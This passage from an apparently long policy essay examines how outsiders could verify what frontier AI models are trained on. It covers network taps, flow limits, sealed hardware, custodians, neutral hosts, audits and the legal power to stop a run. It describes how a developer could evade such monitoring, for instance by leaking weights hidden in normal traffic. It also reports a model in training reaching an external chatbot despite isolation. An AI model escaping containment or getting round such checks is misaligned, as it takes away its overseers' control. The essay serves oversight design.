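A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without involving the AI chips. It often uses a simple glass splitter that sends part of the light down a second fibre. Stock exchanges and phone companies already use taps, so the basic equipment is easy to buy.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the traffic and must produce any piece the verifier later asks for. Splitters let the developer see exactly what the device sends, so it can confirm that no secrets go out with the hashes. With 3,200 random checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreported 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there is.

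The proposal's main aim is to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, but the record of what came in may be more useful for answering questions about data. If the machines start out empty and every cable has a tap, any file the developer trains on must appear somewhere in the incoming traffic. The verifier could then search that traffic as well as the files the developer chose to declare. For a training cluster, this record would serve the same purpose as the airlock in a hospital's secure environment.

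Both conditions are hard to meet. Someone has to make sure that nobody carries in a hard drive. To show that a machine is empty, the verifier can fill its memory with random numbers and then request some of them back at short notice. If the machine has discarded any of them to leave room for hidden data, its reply will be wrong or too slow. Cankaya estimates that checking a group of machines this way takes tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their drives, and describes the first experiments as early work.

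Taps suit data centres that serve customers better than those that run large training runs. A group of a few hundred chips can serve customers with little data from other chips, so a verifier can put a boundary around each group. A large training run may need a boundary around the entire cluster. The alternative is to tap the links between the chips, but these carry so much data that Cankaya expects the verifier to record only random samples.

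### Limiting the flow

Slowing the traffic in and out of a group of chips can rule out some kinds of training without anyone inspecting the traffic. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. That link could carry text for customers, but not the corrections that groups of chips constantly exchange during a large training run. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a similar limit around each rack of 72 chips.

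At one megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 12 days to leave. In a simple training setup, groups of chips working on a model with a trillion weights would have to exchange about two terabytes of corrections at every step. Each exchange would take about 23 days at that rate, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Newer methods exchange much less data, and Scher and Thiergart count progress on such methods among the main threats to verification.

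The rack's ordinary output would only just fit within the strict limit. If each of its 72 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second, the plain text comes to about 0.6 megabytes a second. Chat services usually wrap each token in some 200 bytes of formatting, which would raise this to 29 megabytes a second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights could leave the rack in less than ten hours. The operator would have to strip out the formatting for the limit to be practical.

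Flow limits are good evidence that a group of chips didn't join a frontier training run, but they are almost no evidence of what the group did on its own, because they would hardly affect the training of a small model. One rack could train the largest of Maiwald and colleagues' protein models by itself in under three days. The finished weights would take up about six gigabytes and could be copied out in 100 minutes, even under the limit.

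A developer could also hide weights in traffic that looks normal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a terabyte this way in under three days, unless the verifier can reproduce the model's answers exactly.

### Sealed hardware

Taps and limits are useless if the developer can rewire them unobserved. One answer is to seal the monitoring equipment and the AI chip in the same case. In a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a separate secure processor sits next to the AI chip inside an enclosure that may destroy the chip if someone tries to open it. The secure processor can save copies of the AI chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, and can control which other chips the AI chip communicates with.

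The saved copies could show whether the chip held the declared weights and training examples when each copy was made. Like re-run segments, they are samples, so a brief use of hazardous data could fall between two of them.

Such hardware could prevent training as well as record it. Under some proposals, a large run would start only after several parties had signed an electronic authorisation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no prototype exists, and that nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if one party didn't respond. Baker and colleagues are wary of any device that both monitors and enforces, because whoever controls it could abuse it.

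In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought one version of FlexHEG could probably be ready within two years and added to existing chips. Cankaya, writing in June 2026, didn't expect anyone to make hardware fully tamper-proof against a capable state in the near future, if ever, and planned for cameras and guards instead.

### What people have built by late 2026

Many of the parts exist, but nobody seems to have shown that a complete system works against a determined cheat.

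| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Power meters and methods for estimating use | Proven accuracy on large clusters |
| Re-running | Research software | A secure place to run it, and tests by hostile experts |
| Attestation | A feature of some chips on sale | Hardware that rival states would trust |
| Network taps | Commercial taps and a detailed design for hashing | A tested device that neither side has to trust |
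| Flow limits | Ordinary network equipment that needs small changes | Tests against deliberate evasion |
| Sealed hardware | Designs and early development | A case that withstands a capable state |

Progress has been uneven. Lucid Computing cites a status report by the engineering firm Amodo, which found that the algorithms for re-running had advanced a good deal, but that the security of the re-running machines, the installation of taps and physical protection were not on track. Tests in which experts try to defeat a re-run hadn't started. Amodo is also working on the hashing equipment, and its *Network Traffic Hashing* starts with the basic question of which parts of the traffic to hash.

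*AIBoMGen* (2026), a working prototype, comes closest to a finished training record. A developer submits a model, a dataset and settings to a platform, which trains the model and issues a signed list of everything that went into the training. Anyone can check the signatures and hashes, but the verifier has to trust the platform, much as OpenSAFELY's users trust OpenSAFELY. The prototype handles fairly simple models for tabular and image data.

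Lucid Computing plans a more demanding test at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Over 18 months, it will fit monitoring equipment to two servers with a total of 16 H100 chips, while the institute's experts try to defeat the equipment. Lucid won't see their plan beforehand, and the results will be published even if they are bad. This seems the right way to test such equipment, and people who check medical models could learn from it. But the first round covers where the chips are, how they are used and which model is loaded, not what the model was trained on. Lucid says that the system isn't good enough for a treaty and that nobody knows how to extend it to 100,000 chips.

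If states agreed to stop large training runs tomorrow, they would probably have to switch data centres off and rely on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a summary by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power as the last resort, since it works even when every other check leaves doubts. Cutting the power would be far too blunt for enforcing a rule about training data, because it would stop permitted training too.

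Baker and colleagues point out that interviews and whistleblower protections need no new technology. An employee who knows about the virus file could reveal a single falsified segment that random checks would miss 99% of the time. How well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Adding one small dataset to a training run might take only two or three people.

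## Who would hold the data, the computers and the model in frontier training

In health research, the data holder keeps the records, controls the computers and decides what information leaves. A frontier developer usually does all of this for itself, so if it set up a secure environment for its own training runs, it would be overseeing itself.

Somebody else therefore has to take over at least one of these roles. Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune its best model on a country's health records, so that doctors can ask what is likely to happen to a patient. The health service doesn't want the developer to copy the records, and the developer doesn't want anyone to copy the model. They could arrange the work in three ways:

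| | Developer visits the health service | Custodian guards the developer's data centre | Neutral host takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could cheat most easily | Health service, by copying the model | Developer, by going around the custodian | Host, which has everything |
| Who sees trade secrets | Health service, unless the chips hide them | Custodian, unless it sees only hashes | Host, unless the chips hide them |
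| Who can stop the run | Health service | Developer, and the custodian if it has a switch | Host, or either side by withdrawing its key |
| Who may take the tuned weights | Nobody, by default | Developer, if the custodian agrees | Nobody, unless both sides agree |
| Aim it serves best | Protecting patients, or containing dangerous data | Proof to a verifier | All three, if everyone trusts the host |

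### The developer visits the health service

The developer copies its model into the health service's environment and sends a training program, much as OpenSAFELY's users send their programs. The health service logs what the program reads and can switch the machines off at any time.

Unlike most visiting researchers, an AI company would be bringing in a valuable model that could be stolen. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. A company this worried about theft is unlikely to leave a copy of its best model with a health agency. Chips that hide data from the machine's owner would help, but Bloomfield and colleagues think durably masking sensitive data this way is an unsolved problem and may be impossible.

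It is hard to decide who should hold the tuned weights because they combine the developer's work with traces of patients' records. Low-rank adaptation could separate the two, since it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, perhaps 1% of its size. The health service could keep the add-on while the developer still owned the original. Doctors would need both, so the health service would have to license the original and host it with the add-on. The add-on would need as much protection as a full model. If it had 10 billion weights and the estimate of 3.6 bits per weight applies to it, it could hold about 4.5 gigabytes of memorised records.

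When the licence ends, the developer will want proof that the health service has deleted the original. UK Biobank has struggled to get such proof from the institutions that downloaded its data, and the developer might have the same difficulty.

This arrangement protects patients about as well as existing environments do, and it would suit dangerous virus data for the same reasons. It is much less useful to a verifier, because the health service's logs would cover the fine-tuning but nothing the developer did to the model beforehand.

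### A custodian at the developer's door

The training could instead stay in the developer's data centre, with an outside custodian, perhaps a regulator or an audit firm, controlling what enters and leaves. The custodian would record every incoming training file and hold back the weights until it was satisfied. The health service would send its records encrypted, and the custodian would release the key only for the approved run.

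OpenAI has already built much of the isolation that a secure processing environment needs, but without a custodian. Campbell (2026) reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, that the company was cutting off access after a series of incidents. OpenAI described its wider approach that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three layers of isolation. The innermost limits what the model may do, the next separates the job from the underlying computer, and the outermost cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape this isolation.

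OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the research jobs in which models produce output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also halts if the system itself fails. This off switch doesn't depend on the researchers' own programs, so they don't have to remember to build one in. But pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from existing text, mostly involves no such output, so a custodian would need to ask whether the switch covers it.

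Deciding to intervene can take much longer than halting the training run. On 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞, a model in training managed to send a question to an external chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

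OpenAI built these barriers to contain a model, which is not one of the three aims, but they could still make a custodian's job easier. If training has no live connection, the developer has to bring in the data beforehand, and someone can record it as it enters. At present, only OpenAI enforces the barriers. An internal safety group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

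The developer would have the best chance to cheat because it owns the building. It might bring in a hard drive, run a cable that the custodian doesn't know about, or do the forbidden training somewhere else. The custodian could cheat too, by selling what it learns about the training data to a rival. Recording only hashes would reduce that temptation.

Keeping a trained model inside the secure environment prevents the developer from using it elsewhere but doesn't stop the training run. To stop training, a custodian would need its own access to something like Control Room. The custodian would also soon lose control of the weights if its control covered only the first data centre, because a popular model runs in many. Scher and Thiergart think it promising to keep weights inside a secured data centre and closely monitor how people use them there. The developer has its own reasons to want the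 weights kept safe, so this is probably easier to negotiate than inspection of its training data.

This arrangement is the most useful for a verifier, because the custodian can observe the whole training run instead of only inspecting it at the end, but it is the worst for patients, whose records would leave the health service's computers. The family doctors who objected to Foresight inside the NHS would presumably object more strongly to this.

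### A neutral host

The two sides could also send everything to a third party:

1. The health service sends its records and the developer sends its model, both encrypted.
2. Each side inspects the training program and approves an exact version of it.
3. The host's chips prove that they are running that version, and only then do the two sides release their keys.
4. The program runs, and the result stays with the host until both sides agree to release it.

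Scher and Thiergart describe a similar scheme for testing a model, in which neither side sees the other's secrets. They doubt that existing chips would be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

The host becomes the obvious party to distrust because it physically controls both the records and the model, and a thief who broke in could take both. A neutral host is also hard to find. Cloud companies have the computers, but developers are among their biggest customers, and some cloud companies own shares in developers. University supercomputing centres have fewer conflicts of interest, but they have far fewer chips.

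Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform for dangerous biological data. The platform would be a neutral host, and user fees would support its running costs. This arrangement seems realistic for specialised biological models, which need little computing power. Rival states would find it much harder to agree on a host, and Scher and Thiergart say that work on shared trusted computers has to start early. The small clusters that could re-run samples of a training run wouldn't be big enough to host the whole run.

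The most extreme version is a single national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. This would settle who can refuse a training run, but the project would also put the data, computers and model back under one organisation, whose records outsiders would again have to trust.

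### How much computing each stage needs

Whether any of this is feasible depends on the stage of training. Foresight's dataset had about 10 billion medical events. Written out at ten tokens each, they would come to 100 billion tokens. Suppose the developer's model has a trillion weights, all of which it uses for every token. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, one pass through the records takes

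6 × 10¹² × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²³ operations.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, this run would take about 420,000 chip-hours, or 17 days on 1,000 chips. Cambridge's supercomputer has about 1,000 processors, though they differ in speed. A national facility could therefore manage one such run if it did little else. But developers rarely get the settings right the first time, and ten attempts would take almost six months.

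The chips also have to work closely together. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, for the weight itself and the running totals that guide its corrections. A model with a trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each. An environment that isolates jobs on single machines couldn't train such a model. Training an add-on needs much less memory because the original weights don't change.

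Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 150 times as much computing, or about 62 million chip-hours. That is seven years on 1,000 chips or 26 days on 100,000. The estimate is at least in the right range, since Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours in 2024 for a model with 405 billion weights. Developers now say little about the size of their runs. No health service has anything comparable to xAI's Colossus site, which the company said in 2025 had 200,000 chips.

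The computing needed for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. In the health example, the model might read a patient's history up to 2020 and earn a reward for correctly predicting a stroke in 2022. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which vary enormously in number and length. 日本時事新聞 mentions an OpenAI research project in which 10,000 AI agents worked together on a mathematical problem. The health service could probably host short attempts at prediction, but not a project on that scale.

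Reinforcement learning also makes the record of incoming data a less complete record of the training data, because the model learns from attempts it generates inside the environment. A custodian would have to log the tasks, the graders and at least a sample of the attempts. If the tasks involve searching the web, the developer can bring in a stored copy of the pages, but the model won't learn to handle a live site this way.

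These figures suggest that a developer could fine-tune a model at a data holder's site, but that frontier pre-training will have to stay in the developer's own buildings for the foreseeable future.

### Data that nobody holds

A more basic problem is that much pre-training text comes from the open web, where anyone can copy it, so no data holder can refuse access or set conditions. The health service can do so because developers can't get its records anywhere else.

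A neutral host wouldn't change this. It could refuse to train on a web page that contained a leaked patient file, but the developer would still have the page. Some pre-training data does have a holder, such as a newspaper archive or a textbook publisher, which could in principle insist that developers use the data where it is held. The holder would more likely sell a copy, since it wants payment and not secrecy. Developers also use other models to write training text, in which case the developer is the only data holder.

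A custodian can still help with data that nobody holds by keeping a record of what the developer used and searching that record for known patient files or virus measurements.

### Auditors inside the company

Anthropic has begun to give outsiders access without handing over any of the three roles. In October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as computing and training information, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see much more than the public does and report their conclusions. They are not allowed to own shares in the company.

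An outside audit of a developer closely resembles a secure environment, with the company as data holder, the auditor as visiting researcher, and a check on outputs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had removed material, and list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

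These terms are better than the earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

In health research, a checker at a statistics office has no stake in whether a drug works, but Anthropic is checking a report about itself. Readers can't tell whether a removed passage would have helped a competitor or embarrassed the company. METR's right to say whether its findings depend on removed material is a good partial remedy, but a neutral person who could read the disputed passages and overrule the company would be better.

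In the health example, auditors with this kind of access could search the training files for patients' records and ask engineers where the files came from. They would find it much harder to rule out that the run used a file nobody showed them, because they work on the company's systems and see the company's account of the run.

### Structured transparency

A framework called structured transparency helps to show which guarantees an audit has and which it lacks. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to describe how people can use information for an agreed purpose without exposing it for others. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the developer secretly trained its public model on the health records. The framework has five parts:

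- Input privacy: the auditor's program searches the training files without the auditor reading them, and the developer doesn't see the patient records that the program is looking for.
- Output privacy: the answer reveals no more than it should. A count of matching files is fairly safe, but an auditor who could ask a million such questions might reconstruct the training data.
- Input verification: the auditor has evidence that these are the files the model really learned from.
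- Output verification: both sides have evidence that the agreed program produced the answer.
- Flow governance: nobody can change these rules alone, for example by allowing a more revealing search.

The Five Safes cover output privacy well and input privacy to some extent. They don't really cover input verification, because a health service has little reason to doubt that its own records are genuine. A frontier developer could give the auditor a clean set of files and train on different ones, so the auditor would want hashes and reruns of parts of the training run, as well as access like an employee's.

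The framework lists what the parties need but does not provide it. Flow governance in particular is a matter of law and institutions, and software cannot decide who should be given a key.

### Who can order a stop today

METR can publish its concerns but can't stop a company from going ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the companies' proposals for government oversight also differ on whether the overseer could stop a company. Under OpenAI's plan, the outside evaluator couldn't block the release of a model. Under Anthropic's, which borrows from aviation safety, the government could block or reverse a release if the model failed its tests.

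In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive went further, outlining a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The elements include evaluators embedded in the companies and limits on the pace of development. The law would let the government block risky training as well as releases. An embedded evaluator could become a custodian under such a law, although controlling what enters and leaves is a different job from watching a run and would need more staff.

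OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would create a natural point for an outsider to refuse to let the run continue. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case of the kind the nuclear industry uses.

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must also publish a summary of the content they trained on.

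These powers mainly concern models on the European market. They don't include an express power to halt a training run, and a summary of training content is far too coarse to show whether a particular set of health records was used. The Commission could use its right to evaluate a model to ask for something closer to a custodian's log. But if the developer hadn't kept one during training, the request would come too late.

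The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the United States in July 2026, would require powerful systems to have a means of shutdown and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. It was with a House committee in early September.

### Cost and delay

At about $4 per chip-hour, roughly the price that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, 100,000 chips cost $9.6 million a day. If they all sat idle for the three working days that the Dutch statistics office allows for checking a table, that would cost nearly $29 million.

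A sensible custodian would avoid most of the delay by checking files before the run and records during it, so that only the release of the weights had to wait. Developers can tolerate delay when they choose to. Lotz reports that Anthropic has adopted a trial rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better ones. But Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Delaying only one company would seriously handicap it, so the rule would have to bind its competitors too.

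Slow committees are a better-founded worry. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the committees controlling access to American genetic data can take months to decide. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at blocking research the committees dislike, and appealing is difficult or impossible. A custodian of frontier training would have more power than these committees and more confidential information it could use to avoid explaining its decisions, so it would need, at a minimum, fixed deadlines and an independent appeals process.

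### Capture

A custodian that the developer pays, and that depends on the developer's goodwill for access, will find it hard to be strict. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks more broadly whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If that is right, embedding people to confirm that a company meets its own standards won't achieve much.

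The usual remedies are a levy on all developers instead of a fee from each, and a legal right of entry that a company can't withdraw. Both seem worth having, but they don't solve the shortage of people who understand frontier training and have neither worked nor hoped to work for a developer.

Amodei argues that complying with AI laws shouldn't protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes, and Mowshowitz quotes and supports this argument. A custodian's approval shouldn't protect a developer from such lawsuits either. Otherwise, developers would have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient custodian and use its approval as a defense.

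### Concentration of power

A host that held a nation's health records and several companies' best models would be very powerful, and so would an official who could switch off any of those models. Baker and colleagues propose limiting oversight to very large amounts of computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Requiring several approvals can slow the response to an emergency. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that both technical staff and leaders be able to trigger a pause. The two ideas are compatible if one keyholder can pause a run for a few days, but extending the pause, restarting the run early or releasing the weights requires more than one. A keyholder could still abuse the short pause, for example to delay a company before a product launch, so they should have to justify it in writing afterwards.

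### Flight to laxer hosts

Developers could also move their training to a country with looser rules. Controls on pathogen data face the same problem. How serious it is depends on what data the developer needs. A developer can do its pre-training wherever it finds enough chips and electricity, because the same web data is available everywhere. It can't get England's health records elsewhere unless someone has already leaked them, so the health service can set its own conditions whatever other countries do. For pre-training, a government can make access to its market conditional on a custodian's record of the run, wherever the run took place. That would put pressure on a company that wants European customers, but not on a government training a model for its own use.
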